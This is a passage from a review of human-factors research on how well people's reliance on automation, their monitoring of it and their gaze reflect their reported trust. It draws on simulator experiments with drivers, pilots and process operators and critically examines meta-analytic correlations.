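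An aid's overall reliability doesn't show this difference either. In *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, Wickens, Dixon and colleagues recorded where people looked while they flew a simulated drone, searched the ground and monitored the aircraft's instruments. Two of the groups had aids that were 60% reliable, but one group's aid tended to give false alerts and the other's tended to miss faults. The results were consistent with Meyer's distinction.

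### Whether trust explains the effect of reliability

When a system becomes more reliable, people may both trust it more and use it more. The increase in trust could cause the increase in use, or the two could rise separately. Researchers try to tell these apart with a mediation analysis. They estimate how much trust rises with reliability and how much behaviour changes with trust at a given level of reliability, then multiply the two estimates. For example, if a more reliable alarm raises trust by 2 points, and each point of trust goes with 5 percentage points more compliance, then trust accounts for 10 percentage points of the increase in compliance.

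*Trust and the Compliance–Reliance Paradigm* (Chancey, Bliss and colleagues, 2017) applied this idea to alarms. Its 88 participants flew a simulated aircraft while using a signalling system that was either 60% or 90% reliable. The system's errors were mostly false alarms or mostly misses, and half the participants faced higher risk than the rest. Chancey and colleagues proposed that trust explains behaviour only when a person has an obvious choice to make and something to lose. An alarm presents a choice because the person has to respond or ignore it, but silence usually doesn't. They therefore expected trust to explain the effect of false alarms on compliance, but not the effect of misses on reliance.

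Patton cites the experiment as one of three in which trust mediated the relation between reliability and dependence. This is some of the better evidence that behaviour can reflect trust. But if the proposed conditions are right, they limit how far the measure generalises, because compliance could be a fair sign of trust in a risky task but a poor one when little is at stake.

A weakness of the analysis is that experimenters can set a system's reliability but can't assign people a level of trust. An attentive participant might notice more of the system's mistakes, and so both report less trust and ignore more alarms. Reported trust and reliance would then be correlated even if trust had no effect on what people did.

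### Difficulty and self-confidence

Patton's dissertation tested whether people turn to automation more when a task gets harder. In her first experiment, 155 undergraduates played a warehouse game. Packages filled a truck on one half of the screen, and the player had three seconds to dispatch it once it was full. On the other half, the player matched package barcodes, which had easily confused letters in the difficult version. The automation showed the word "DISPATCH" over the truck and made two errors in every 15 trucks. Players tried each version with and without the automation, then chose whether to have it on for another block.

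Accuracy on the barcodes was 81% in the difficult version and 93% in the easy one. But the share of players who chose the automation did not differ significantly between the two versions (60% and 55%, p = .26). Nor did their self-confidence in the truck task, which they rated at 6.33 out of 10 in the difficult version and 6.55 in the easy one. They may not have noticed how much worse they were doing. The added difficulty was also in the barcode task, which the automation did not directly help with.

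Players who never chose the automation trusted it less than those who chose it once or twice, but those who chose it twice trusted it no more than those who chose it once. Never choosing the automation in this game was therefore a better indicator of trust than choosing it repeatedly. The more often a group chose the automation, the lower its self-confidence was. To avoid influencing the choice, Patton asked about trust only after players had made it and played the block. The results therefore do not show whether low trust led players to refuse the automation or refusing it led them to rate their trust lower.

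The order of the blocks also affected reliance. Players who had first done the task by hand chose the automation more often than those who had started with the automation (p = .04). The groups did not differ in trust or self-confidence, the two attitudes that are supposed to produce reliance, and self-confidence exceeded trust by about one point in both. Patton suggests that starting by hand made the benefit of the automation easier to see.

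Patton's second experiment made the automated task itself harder. Fifty people had to find the one hostile ship among 5, 10, 15 or 20 by working out which was following their own ship. Software highlighted the likely candidates and raised accuracy from 26% to 43%. How often people used the software did not differ significantly across the four levels of difficulty (p = .13). They used it on 52% of trials with five ships and 63% with twenty, a significant difference when Patton compared only those two levels (p = .03). This is modest evidence because four levels offer six pairs to compare, although the two extremes are the natural pair to pick.

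The software was also less accurate when there were more ships. It highlighted the hostile one 89% of the time with five ships and 62% with twenty, so people used it more when it was less accurate. This is more likely because they needed more help than because they trusted it more, so greater use does not necessarily indicate greater trust. The correlation between trust and use was .25, which was not quite significant (p = .08).

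The third experiment covered a wider range of difficulty and had 86 participants in the final analysis. Patton tried to change how hard 15 ships seemed by first showing people either 2 or 28, but both groups rated 15 ships about equally difficult. The results are still some of the most useful in this literature, because she measured trust and use at each level of difficulty.

| Number of ships | Accuracy | Use of the software | Correlation between trust and use |
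|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 74% | 45% | −.21 |
| 15 | 56% | 78% | .16 |
| 28 | 49% | 83% | .31 |

People used the software far more with 15 ships than with 2, but not because they trusted it more. In the group that saw both, mean trust was 3.20 with 2 ships and 3.21 with 15, while self-confidence fell from 3.31 to 2.43. Patton's statistical model included the number of ships, trust, self-confidence, and people's ratings of workload and difficulty, and only the number of ships and self-confidence predicted use.

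The correlations in the last column show that people who trusted the software more tended to use it more with 28 ships but less with 2, though the correlation with 2 ships was not significant. The two correlations come from different groups of just over 40 people each. If each person is treated as one data point, chance alone would produce a gap this large roughly 2% of the time. The finding needs repeating, but it suggests that even the direction of the relation between trust and use may change with difficulty, within the same game and with the same software.

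### Military pilots and four kinds of automation

Most participants in these experiments were students or people recruited online. In *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025) instead tested 17 US Army aviators with an average of nearly 2,200 flight hours. In each of four five-minute trials, the aviators simultaneously monitored a system, handled communications, tracked a target and managed resources. Automation was available for all four tasks and was 70% or 90% reliable, depending on the trial.

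Ranes and colleagues recorded whether aviators switched the automation on unasked (delegation), whether they accepted a prompt that appeared when their performance dropped (compliance), and how long they left the automation on, which the paper calls reliance. Before they started, the aviators filled in a questionnaire on their general tendency to trust automation, and after each trial they filled in the Jian checklist.

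Neither questionnaire predicted any of the three behaviours. The checklist's p-values were .99 for delegation and .386 for compliance, and both questionnaires had p-values above .48 for how long the automation was switched on. The aviators also used the automation about equally at 70% and 90% reliability. Ranes and colleagues suggest that both levels seemed good enough to people busy with other tasks.

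The subtask affected the aviators' own decisions to switch the automation on much more. They delegated resource management in 59 of 68 cases and tracking in 51, but communications in only 25 and system monitoring in 24. When they were prompted to switch it on, the subtask made no significant difference. They accepted prompts more often when they felt busier, with an average workload rating of 20.8 when they accepted and 15.9 when they didn't. Choosing to switch the automation on and agreeing to do so when prompted therefore seem to have different causes, much like the two responses to an alarm.

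Ranes and colleagues conclude that belief and behaviour diverge, and that questionnaires poorly predict what aviators do. These questionnaires did predict poorly in this simulation, but the experiment was too small to show that trust and use are unrelated. With 17 people, a simple correlation would have to be about .63 to have an 80% chance of being detected. Repeated trials raise that chance somewhat, but the experiment could easily have missed a moderate relation.

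The questionnaires were also a poor match for the behaviour, because the aviators filled in the checklist once per trial but made separate decisions about four subtasks. An aviator who trusted the automation to manage resources but not to handle communications could report only one level of trust. Reliance differed greatly between subtasks, perhaps because trust differed in ways the checklist didn't capture, or perhaps because tracking a target needs constant attention and is tiresome to do by hand. Ratings for each subtask would have helped to separate these explanations.

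### Scores from different experiments

Even in the same task, groups with similar trust in automation can differ in how much they use it. In both of Jieun Lee's replications, mean trust in the pump was about 79 out of 100, but the operators left it on automatic 64% of the time in the first and 27% in the second. Both groups were Japanese students using the same simulated plant. The second group were all engineering students, half of them women, and did one run in each condition instead of four, but it isn't clear which of these differences mattered.

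Muir and Moray's operators used automatic control only 12% of the time. To explain the difference, Jieun Lee suggests that people have become more used to automation since the 1980s, and that her first group may have lacked confidence in controlling the pump by hand. Muir and Moray also paid their operators a bonus, and Lee did not. A researcher who saw only the three percentages might attribute the whole difference to trust.

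Comparisons within one experiment avoid much of this trouble. Each operator in the first replication saw both accurate and faulty displays, so differences between people can't explain why trust was eight points lower with the varying error. Time on automatic was also lower, by two percentage points. But there is no way to tell whether this is a bigger or smaller response than the 11-point difference in use between the easiest and hardest ship searches in Patton's second experiment, because an operator can leave a pump on automatic for an hour out of habit, while Patton's participants had to turn the software on again in every trial.

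To put such responses on a common scale, researchers would need to know how use relates to trust in each task. Patton's third experiment comes closest to measuring this, and the relation there differed at each level of difficulty.

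## Simulator studies of gaze in driving and flight

An operator can leave a pump on automatic for an hour without making another decision about it, but her eyes still move several times a second. Her gaze can therefore show changes that a record of switch positions would miss. Researchers have to turn eye positions into a score, and their choice of score affects what they find.

### From eye positions to scores

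An eye tracker films the eyes and estimates where they are pointing. Software divides the record into fixations, during which the eye rests on one spot, and saccades, the quick jumps in between. The minimum length of a fixation is a convention. *Situational Awareness, Driver's Trust in Automated Driving Systems and Secondary Task Performance* (Petersen, Robert and colleagues, 2019) used 120 milliseconds, which would be 30 consecutive readings on a tracker that takes 250 a second.

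The researcher then assigns each fixation to an area of interest, such as the road or a tablet. These areas can't be too small or too close together. *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation* (Vogl, Atchley and colleagues, 2025) used a tracker accurate to between half a degree and one degree of visual angle. At 80 cm from a screen, one degree is about 1.4 cm, which is enough to confuse two neighbouring dials.

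Dwell time is how long the eyes rest on an area, usually as a share of the total time. When the area is the road, Petersen and colleagues call this share the monitoring ratio. Monitoring frequency is how often the driver's gaze switches between the road and everything else. Suppose one driver looks at the road 6 times a minute for 2 seconds each time, and another looks 12 times a minute for 1 second. Both have a monitoring ratio of 20%, but the second driver's monitoring frequency is twice as high.

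Neither score shows the order in which people look at things. Gaze transition entropy does, by measuring how hard it is to predict the next area from the current one. Cui, Sato and colleagues (2024), in *Gaze transition entropy as a measure of attention allocation*, give the formula:

H = −Σᵢ p(i) Σⱼ p(j|i) log₂ p(j|i)

Here p(i) is the share of looks that go to area i, and p(j|i) is the chance that the next look goes to area j when the current one is at area i. The inner sum measures how uncertain the next look is from one area, and the outer sum averages this over all areas.

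Suppose a pilot has a tracking display, some gauges and a radio panel. Half her looks are at the tracking display. From there she is equally likely to look at the gauges or the radio, and she always looks straight back at the tracking display afterwards. After a look at the tracking display, the uncertainty about where she will look next is −(0.5 × log₂ 0.5 + 0.5 × log₂ 0.5) = 1 bit. After a look at the gauges or the radio, it is 0. Her gaze transition entropy is therefore 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 0 + 0.25 × 0 = 0.5 bits.

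The table compares her with two other invented pilots. It also gives stationary gaze entropy, −Σᵢ p(i) log₂ p(i), which measures how evenly a pilot's looks are spread over the areas, regardless of their order.

| Pattern | Share of looks at each display | Stationary entropy | Transition entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always returns to the tracking display | 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 | 1.50 bits | 0.5 bits |
| Goes round the three displays in a fixed order | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1.58 bits | 0 bits |
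| Picks either of the other two displays at random | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1.58 bits | 1 bit |

The last two pilots look at each display equally often, so only transition entropy tells them apart.

Entropy is hard to compare between tasks. If every look must move to a different area, the highest possible transition entropy is 1 bit with three areas and 2 bits with five, so a display with more areas can raise the score by itself. The result also depends on whether researchers count two fixations in a row on the same area as a transition. *Structural Coupling Between Shannon Entropy and Dwell-Time Entropy* (2026) points out that researchers can calculate entropy from the number of fixations or from how long they last. An area that someone checks often but briefly has a larger share by the first method than by the second.

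### Drivers with a side task

Hergeth, Lorenz and colleagues (2016), in *Keep your scanners peeled*, tested whether gaze could measure trust in a self-driving car. In a simulator, 35 drivers worked on a visually demanding task while the car drove itself. The researchers scored how often the drivers monitored the automation and compared this with reports of dispositional, situational and learned trust.

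Overall, drivers who reported more trust monitored the car less often. This held while they were busy with the side task, the result most relevant to situational trust. Monitoring also became less frequent as trust rose over the session, which is the relevant result for learned trust. Hergeth and colleagues concluded that gaze was a more direct measure of trust than other behaviour, and that with further refinement it might be used to infer a driver's trust.

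The change over the session is weaker evidence than the difference between drivers. Drivers could look up less after half an hour because they are absorbed in the side task or have found that little happens on the road. Their trust would probably rise over the same period, even if it had no effect on where they looked. The sample of 35 was also better suited to showing the direction of the relation than its strength, since a correlation of −.4 would have a 95% confidence interval from about −.65 to −.08.

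*Gaze behaviour and electrodermal activity* added a measure of skin conductance, which rises when stress or excitement makes people sweat slightly. Drivers who reported more trust watched the road less, looked more at their side task, and had lower skin conductance. The two gaze results largely overlap, because drivers who look away from the road mostly look at the side task. Gaze and skin conductance together predicted reported trust better than either did alone.

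Skin conductance could plausibly add to what gaze shows about trust. A driver who trusts the car and one who is only absorbed in a video may look at the road equally rarely, but the second might be more tense. However, adding a second predictor nearly always improves a model's fit to the people it was built on. It would be more useful to test how well the two measures together predict trust in new drivers, preferably with a different side task, since an exciting video can also raise skin conductance. Other bodily signals have been less helpful. In Petersen and colleagues' experiment, reported trust differed between conditions, but heart rate and its variability did not.

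In *How the initial level of trust in automated driving impacts drivers’ behaviour*, Manchon, Bueno and Navarro (2022) sent a trust questionnaire to 90 potential participants and chose the 20 with the highest trust and the 20 with the lowest. In the simulator, the car drove itself along a motorway at 130 km/h while the drivers could read, text, play games on a tablet or do nothing. The high-trust group watched the road less and spent more time on other activities. Trust rose in both groups.

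Comparing only the extremes makes a relation easier to detect, but also makes it look stronger than it would be among ordinary drivers. The groups also differed in gender, as 14 of the 20 trustful drivers were men, compared with 6 of the 20 distrustful ones. The result is also partly circular, because one of the nine questions on the trust scale asked whether people could confidently focus on other activities instead of monitoring the driving environment. People who said yes to that question then did so in the simulator, so the comparison is partly a test of whether people can predict their own behaviour.

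Experiments that change people's trust avoid some of these problems. Manchon and colleagues cite one in which drivers who received positive information about automated driving took longer glances at a side task than drivers whose trust the experimenters had lowered. If both groups had the same car and side task, the difference is hard to explain without trust.

### When the ratio changes and the frequency doesn't

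Petersen and colleagues had 30 drivers search for a letter Q among Os on a touchscreen while a simulated car drove itself at 70 mph. The car couldn't steer around stopped vehicles, so the driver had to take over when one blocked the lane. Drivers earned a point for each completed search, lost 15 points for getting too close to a stopped vehicle, and lost 25 for a collision or emergency stop. The highest scorers won cash.

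Every driver did three sessions of about ten minutes. In one, the car gave no messages. In another, it announced "Stopped vehicle ahead". In the third, it followed this with either "No action needed" or "Take control now".

| Messages | Reported trust | Monitoring ratio | Monitoring frequency | Time before taking control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.8 | 18.0% | 0.44 per second | 9.1 seconds |
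| Warning | 30.6 | 12.0% | 0.36 per second | 8.0 seconds |
| Warning and instruction | 31.3 | 12.5% | 0.36 per second | 9.9 seconds |

Both kinds of message raised trust and lowered the monitoring ratio (p = .025 across the three sessions). Monitoring frequency, which Hergeth and colleagues had found to be related to trust, did not differ significantly (p = .41). This might suggest that frequency is a poor measure of trust.

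The averages suggest a simpler explanation, that drivers looked at the road both less often and for less time. If each look involves two switches, one there and one back, drivers without messages looked up about once every 4.5 seconds for 0.8 seconds, and drivers with the warning alone looked up about once every 5.6 seconds for 0.7 seconds. The number of looks and their length each fell by roughly 18%, and together these account for the one-third drop in the ratio. Frequency changed in the expected direction, but by less than the ratio did and with more noise. The experiment gives little reason to think that trust affects how long people look but not how often.

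It is also unclear how much of the drop in looking was due to trust. Without messages, drivers had to find the stopped vehicles themselves. Once the car announced them, drivers had less reason to look at the road, even if their trust in the car had not changed. Any experiment that raises trust by giving people information is likely to have this problem.

Petersen and colleagues also treated a longer wait before taking control as a sign of trust. Drivers waited longest when they got instructions and least when they got only warnings. By this measure, they trusted the car more with instructions than with warnings alone, though reported trust and gaze did not differ between these two conditions. But the instruction "Take control now" came about nine seconds after the stopped vehicle appeared, and drivers took over at 9.9 seconds on average, so those who got instructions may simply have been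 waiting for it.

### Making the automation less reliable

Researchers can also test a gaze measure by varying the automation's reliability and checking whether people's gaze changes. In a 2019 experiment with simulated drones, participants searched six video feeds for targets with help from the drones' onboard automation. The automation was either 95% or 50% reliable, and the researchers told only some participants how reliable it was. Participants looked at the less reliable automation more often and for longer in total.

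A measure of trust should show people looking more when automation is less reliable, but a large difference in reliability also changes the task. When automation is right only half the time, people have to find most of the targets themselves, so some of the extra looking is searching for targets rather than checking the automation. Telling people the reliability in advance, which the researchers called priming, is a cleaner test because the automation behaves the same whether or not people know. Priming could affect trust, and it also changed how people searched, including how far their eyes moved between fixations.

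Gaze doesn't always follow reliability. In *Detecting automation failures in a simulated supervisory control environment* (2019), 96 people supervised three automated displays that were 70%, 85% and 95% reliable. They looked at all three about equally and noticed failures about equally well on each. The paper attributes this to people trusting multiple displays as a single system by default. If so, gaze accurately reflected people's trust, but that trust was badly calibrated to each display's reliability. By contrast, when Muir and Moray's operators distrusted one component, they did not come to distrust the others.

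The difference between 70% and 95% reliability may also have been too small for participants to notice while working. An error rate of 50% is obvious after a few minutes, but rates of 30% and 5% can be hard to tell apart for some time, especially if people miss many of the errors. In the three-display experiment, participants failed to detect the automation's misses about two and a half times as often as its false alarms. Without ratings of trust in each display, it is unclear whether participants looked at the displays equally because they trusted them equally, or whether their trust differed and gaze was too insensitive a measure to detect it.

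### The Old Dominion and NASA experiments

Researchers at Old Dominion University and NASA's Langley Research Center have studied trust and gaze together in a long series of experiments. They use the Multi-Attribute Task Battery, a NASA program that puts several flight-like tasks on one screen. Participants use a joystick to keep a drifting target inside a square while also watching four gauges, helped by a signal that turns red when it detects a fault. The signal is 70% reliable, so in a typical session 28 warnings are right and 12 are false alarms. The researchers treat dwell time on the gauges' part of the screen as monitoring of the automated task.

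*Automation trust and attention allocation in multitasking workspace* (Karpinsky and colleagues, 2018) made the joystick task harder without changing the signal. People looked at the automated task less and also trusted the signal less, so it would have been wrong to interpret the drop in looking as a rise in trust.

In the first of two experiments by Karpinsky and colleagues, trust statistically accounted for part of the effect of task difficulty on how much people looked at the gauges. This is consistent with people neglecting the gauges because they trusted the signal less. The second experiment did not replicate this result.

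Sato, Islam and colleagues (2022), in *Task priority reduces an adverse effect of task load on automation trust*, propose that looking affects trust, whereas the usual assumption is that trusting more reduces looking. They suggest that people who are busy with the joystick see less of what the signal does, so they misjudge how good it is. On this account, looking more would increase trust in a system that deserves it. Both effects could operate at once, and a correlation between trust and gaze would then show only their net effect.

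Sato and colleagues gave each participant a target for the joystick task to separate priority from difficulty. One group had to do better than in practice, and the other was allowed to do worse. Participants also managed fuel tanks by hand. The final analysis included 34 of the 40 participants.

| Comparison | Time on the automated task | Performance-based trust (out of 60) |
|---|---|---|
| Easy joystick task | 13% | 44.2 |
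| Hard joystick task | 11% | 41.6 |
| Allowed to do worse with the joystick | 14% | 43.0 |
| Had to do better with the joystick | 10% | 42.8 |

The instruction changed dwell time twice as much as difficulty did, but average trust was nearly the same in the two groups. With 17 people in each group, the data can't rule out a moderate difference in trust. Still, this is good evidence that dwell time can change substantially for reasons other than trust.

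The results from the group that had to do better also count against the idea that less looking lowers trust. This group looked at the automated task least, yet its performance-based trust averaged 42.8 with both the easy and the hard joystick task. The whole effect of difficulty on this kind of trust came from the other group, whose average fell from 45.5 to 40.4. Sato and colleagues had expected the opposite. Participants also filled in the Jian checklist, which showed no clear effect of difficulty or priority.

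In another experiment from the programme, half the participants believed that doing badly would mean a longer session. When tracking was harder, trust was slightly lower among participants without this threat and slightly higher among those with it. Dwell time on the gauges did not clearly differ between any of the conditions.

Despite these complications, people who trust the signal more seem to look at it less. Sato, Inman and colleagues (2023) combined three of the group's experiments in *A Meta-Analytic Approach to Investigating the Relationship Between Human-Automation Trust and Attention*. They found that looking at the automated task correlated negatively with performance-based trust, but found no such relation for trust based on process or purpose.

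The questions on the trust scale may explain this. The performance questions are about how well the aid works, and one example is whether its advice reliably helps the person do well. Someone who thinks it does has less reason to check it. The process questions are about whether people understand how the aid will help them, and someone who understands an unreliable aid well can watch it closely for that reason. A researcher who averaged the three kinds of trust into one score might therefore find only a weak relation with gaze. Combining three experiments makes the estimate more precise, but all three used a similar task, so it can't show whether the relation holds for other tasks.

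The negative correlation and Karpinsky and colleagues' results can both be true, because the relation between trust and gaze can differ between people and within each person, as the relation between trust and use may have done in the pasteurisation plant. At either level of difficulty, people who trust the signal more could look at it less, while a harder joystick task lowers both trust and looking in everyone. Ranking people by gaze would then be correct when they do the same task, but inferring a change in one person's trust between tasks from their gaze would get the direction wrong.

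Changes over time give the measure more support. In *Automation to autonomy*, Sato, Chancey and Yamani (2025) had 75 people do the joystick and gauge tasks in three sessions. Performance-based trust rose over the sessions and people looked at the automated task less, as Hergeth and colleagues had found within a single session. Describing the signal as an autonomous agent rather than as automation made no difference.

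As in the driving study, practice could produce the same pattern. Researchers could check this by continuing the study until trust stops changing. In *Driver Adaptation to Partially Automated Driving in Urban Environments* (2026), trust in a reliable car rose slightly over the early drives and then stayed fairly level. If drivers in such a study kept looking less and less after trust levelled off, something other than trust would have to be the cause.

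### Trust and unpredictable gaze

*Gaze transition entropy and automation trust in a multitasking workspace* (Yamani, Jackson and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed data from the same programme using entropy. People with higher performance-based trust had more random eye movements, and again there was no clear relation for process-based or purpose-based trust. Perhaps people who trust the signal relax and let their eyes wander, while people who doubt it keep to a strict routine of checks.

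Cui and colleagues' results suggest another interpretation. They also reanalysed one of the programme's experiments, in which people handled radio messages along with the joystick and gauges. Transition entropy fell from 0.23 with the easy joystick task to 0.19 with the hard one, because people looked at the target more and moved between displays more predictably. The signal was 70% reliable throughout, so the fall came from the demands of steering, not from any change in the automation.

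More radio messages raised gaze entropy, although Cui and colleagues had expected them to lower it too. Entropy was 0.19 for people who received 4 messages in a session and 0.22 for those who received 16. The researchers suggest that people began checking the radio display in anticipation of the next message. Two ways of making the work harder thus moved entropy in opposite directions by similar amounts, so even the claim that busy people have a more predictable gaze doesn't hold for every task.

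Spare attention could explain Yamani and colleagues' correlation between trust and entropy, even if neither directly affects the other. People who find the joystick task easy can look around more freely, and they may also trust the signal more, as people in this programme often did when the task was easier. Researchers could test this by comparing people with equal steering skill at the same level of difficulty to see whether trust still correlates with entropy.

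The correlation is also slightly puzzling next to the 2023 meta-analysis. Sato and colleagues measured dwell time on three tasks, and the gauges got the smallest share. Looking at the gauges even less should usually make gaze more predictable, yet people with more trust looked at them less and had more random gaze. Both findings could hold if these people checked the gauges briefly and at irregular moments, since dwell time depends on how long they looked and transition entropy depends on the order in which they looked at the tasks. *Measurement of Trust in Automation* notes that attempts to infer trust from eye-movement patterns have given inconsistent results, and one correlation in one kind of task does little to change that.

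### A place to look and something else to look at

Gaze works best as a measure of trust when the automation or its task has its own area of the scene. Kohn and colleagues recommend eye tracking for such tasks, and the gauges in the Old Dominion experiments are a good example. Without a separate area, the same look can have either of two purposes. Patton's ship-finding software highlighted likely candidates among the ships that people were already searching. A long look at a highlighted ship could mean that the person was checking the software or just looking for the hostile ship.

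The problem also arises when a task passes back and forth between the person and the automation. Vogl and colleagues tested 24 US Army aviators on a version of the same NASA program in which the automation could take over any of four tasks. They counted dwell time on a task as distrust only while that task was automated. In some sessions the system suggested a handover and the aviator decided, while in others the system took over tasks and returned them without the aviator's approval.

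Aviators spent less time looking at automated tasks when they controlled the handovers, but after correction for multiple comparisons the difference was significant for only one of the four tasks, fuel management (p = .049). Vogl and colleagues concluded that this control improved trust. Questionnaire ratings of the automation's performance and of how well aviators understood it did not differ significantly (p = .40 and .89). An aviator who may get a task back at any moment has a reason to watch it however much she trusts the automation, so the change in gaze may reflect the handover rule more than trust.

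Where people should look can also change with the degree of automation. *From Initial to Situational Automation Trust* (2026) measured the share of looking time people spent on the instruments in three modes. This share averaged 32% in the semi-automated mode, 7% in the automated mode and under 1% in the manual mode. In the manual mode, looking at the instruments can't be a sign of distrust in automation, because no automation is running. Much of the large gap between the other two modes probably comes from differences in what people had to do. A cut-off that separated wary from trusting people in the semi-automated mode would classify nearly everyone in the automated mode as trusting.

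For gaze to reflect trust, something else must also compete for the driver's eyes. A driver with nothing else to look at loses nothing by watching the road, so by sampling theory she should watch it whether or not she trusts the car. Hergeth and colleagues gave drivers a reason to look away with a demanding side task, and Petersen and colleagues strengthened that reason with points and cash. A phone call or a radio programme wouldn't work as well, because drivers can listen and watch the road at the same time.

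The competing task has to be the same for everyone, or else gaze will reflect the task's appeal as well as trust, as it did in Zhang and colleagues' study, where drivers had variety shows and news. Manchon and colleagues let drivers choose what to do, which is closer to how people would use a self-driving car. But someone who dislikes games and gets carsick when reading may watch the road for half an hour while trusting the car completely.

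## Reviews that pool the studies

Most of the experiments described so far had few participants, and their results often conflict. A review can pool these results to estimate how closely behaviour follows reported trust across studies. Patton did this in the first chapter of her dissertation, and later published a review of the same question with Christopher Wickens.

### The average correlation between trust and reliance

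Patton looked for papers that measured trust with a questionnaire and also recorded whether people switched the automation on or agreed with its output. Her table lists 25 correlations between trust and reliance, from ten papers. They range from −.23 to .71 and average .15, though her discussion gives the average as .13. Either way, differences in trust account for only about 2% of the variance in reliance. If you picked two people at random from a group with a correlation of .15, there would be about a 55% chance that the one who trusted the automation more also relied on it more.

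Patton calls .15 a weighted average, but it is the unweighted average of all 25 correlations. Weighting them by the number of participants gives about .165, so the small studies aren't the reason the average is low. If anything, the average may be too high, because papers don't always report non-significant correlations in full. Wiczorek and Meyer gave the figure for a significant correlation with reliance in the narrow sense but not for a non-significant one with compliance, and Patton left out many other papers because they reported too few statistics. The published article, *The relationship of trust and dependence* (Patton and Wickens, 2024), also describes the average correlation across people as quite low.

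The wide range is partly due to small samples. To find the margin of error around a correlation r from n people, statisticians convert it to another scale:

z = ½ × ln((1 + r) / (1 − r)), with a standard error of about 1/√(n − 3)

Muir and Moray's six operators gave a correlation of .71, for which z is .89 and the standard error is 1/√3, or .58. This standard error gives a wide 95% interval, from −.24 to .97 (.89 ± 1.96 × .58, converted back to correlations). If the same correlation had come from 360 people, the largest sample in Patton's table, the interval would run only from .65 to .76.

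Small samples don't explain the whole range. Pharmer and colleagues found a correlation of .45 between trust and compliance in 72 people (95% interval .24 to .62), while one of the correlations from Huegli and colleagues was −.22 in 98 people (−.40 to −.02). The intervals don't overlap. Comparing two extremes exaggerates the contrast, but the correlations are more than four standard errors apart. The relation between trust and reliance probably differs between experiments. If so, the average may be a poor estimate for any particular experiment.

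### When reliability or workload changes

Patton and Wickens also examined experiments that varied how reliable the automation was. Higher reliability raised trust ratings twice as much as it raised reliance. For example, if a better aid raised trust by 20 points out of 100, people might use it only 10 percentage points more. A researcher who assumed that trust and reliance change equally would underestimate the change in trust by half. The ratio is only a rough guide, because trust ratings and use are measured in different units.

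This finding is compatible with the low correlation across people. A more reliable aid can make everyone trust and use it more, even if the people who trust it most are not the ones who use it most.

Reliance can also respond to reliability when trust ratings don't. In *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation* (Holland, Perry and Neyedli, 2024), people identified colours with an aid whose reliability rose from 50% to 100% for one group and fell from 100% to 50% for the other. Their use of the aid followed its reliability, but trust did not differ between the groups at any point. Perhaps people react to an aid's latest mistakes before they revise their general opinion of it.

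For workload, Patton found too few figures to calculate an average, and the studies had conflicting results. In Chien and colleagues' study, people with a heavier workload trusted the automation and complied with it more, but relied on it less in the narrow sense. In Zhang and Yang's, a heavier workload changed neither trust nor reliance, but people spent less time looking at the automated task. Since trust stayed the same, this seems better evidence that monitoring can fall for other reasons than that trust and monitoring are negatively related, though Patton considers it consistent with such a relation.

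### How much evidence supports the monitoring result

Patton averaged the correlations between trust and monitoring and got −.31, about twice as strong as the correlation for reliance. She concluded that monitoring may be the best behavioural measure of trust.

That average rests on three correlations from two groups of people. Two of them, −.25 for dispositional trust and −.27 for situational trust, come from the same 35 drivers in Hergeth and colleagues' simulator study. The third, −.41, comes from Muir and Moray's six operators and has the same weight as each of the others. If the drivers are counted once and each person is treated as one data point, the combined correlation is about −.28, with a 95% interval from −.55 to .05, so the true relation could be fairly strong or absent.

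Patton found a third study, by Pak and colleagues, in which 45 people could click to reveal more information before accepting or rejecting the automation's suggestion. People with more trust in the automation clicked more often (r = .35). Including this study brings her average to −.14, and other ways of averaging change it further.

| Method of averaging | Gaze studies only | Including the clicking study |
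|---|---|---|
| Each correlation counts equally, as in Patton's chapter | −.31 | −.14 |
| Weighted by number of participants | −.27 | −.04 |
| Weighted, with Hergeth and colleagues' drivers counted once | −.28 | .05 |

Patton prefers the average without the clicking study, because clicking and then reading takes more effort than glancing. That is reasonable for an estimate about gaze. But the extra effort would explain only why people check less often overall, not why the more trusting people checked more. Clicking and glancing are both ways of verifying the automation's work, so the study is a reason not to assume that all checking has the same relation to trust.

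### Why about half of gaze studies find a relation

*Do the Eyes Have It?* (J. R. Lee and Robert Gutzwiller, 2025) reviewed a larger set of gaze studies. About half of the 22 articles it covered reported a significant negative relation between gaze and trust, and the other half found none.

Eleven of the 22 experiments found a significant negative correlation between gaze and trust, far more than chance would produce. If the two were unrelated, about one experiment in 40 would find such a correlation by chance, so 22 experiments should produce one at most. Getting 11 by chance would take about 440 experiments, with nearly all the failures unpublished. Researchers can make a false result more likely by trying several gaze scores and reporting only the one that gives a significant correlation, but even five unrelated scores would produce a false result only about 12% of the time. So at least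 some of the studies probably detected a real relation.

One explanation for the other half is low statistical power, meaning too few participants to detect a relation reliably. If the true correlation were −.3 in every task and every experiment had 43 participants, about half of the experiments would produce a significant result. Each would need about 85 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting the correlation. Many gaze studies are much smaller. If the true correlation were −.25, as in Hergeth and colleagues' result for dispositional trust, a repeat with 35 drivers would have only about a 30% chance of detecting it.

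The studies may also disagree because they measure different things. *Measurement of Trust in Automation* lists the frequency and duration of fixations as the main gaze measures, and notes that glances count only while trust in the automation is relevant. A researcher who also counted glances made while the automation was idle would include glances unrelated to trust.

Studies also score trust differently. In Sato and colleagues' meta-analysis, only performance-based trust, one of three kinds, was related to gaze. If performance-based trust correlated at −.40 with gaze, the other two kinds did not correlate with gaze, and all three correlated at .5 with each other, their average would correlate at only −.16 with gaze. One researcher could therefore find a clear relation and another almost none in the same people because they scored the questionnaire differently.

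Finally, the relation may really differ between tasks. *Transparent systems, opaque results* gives a reason to expect this for reliance. A harder task can make people depend more on an aid, even when they would do better alone, which Wickens and Dixon compared to hanging on to a "concrete life preserver". But if the aid also makes more mistakes on the harder task, people may trust and use it less. The balance between these effects could vary by task. For gaze, the relation should disappear when there is nothing else worth looking at.

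Counting significant results can't distinguish between these explanations. Suppose that half the tasks have a true correlation of −.6 and the other half have none. If each experiment had 43 participants, nearly all the experiments in the first half would find a significant result and few in the second half would. The count would be about the same if every task had a correlation of −.3. It would also be the same if the difference came from the gaze scores instead of the tasks.

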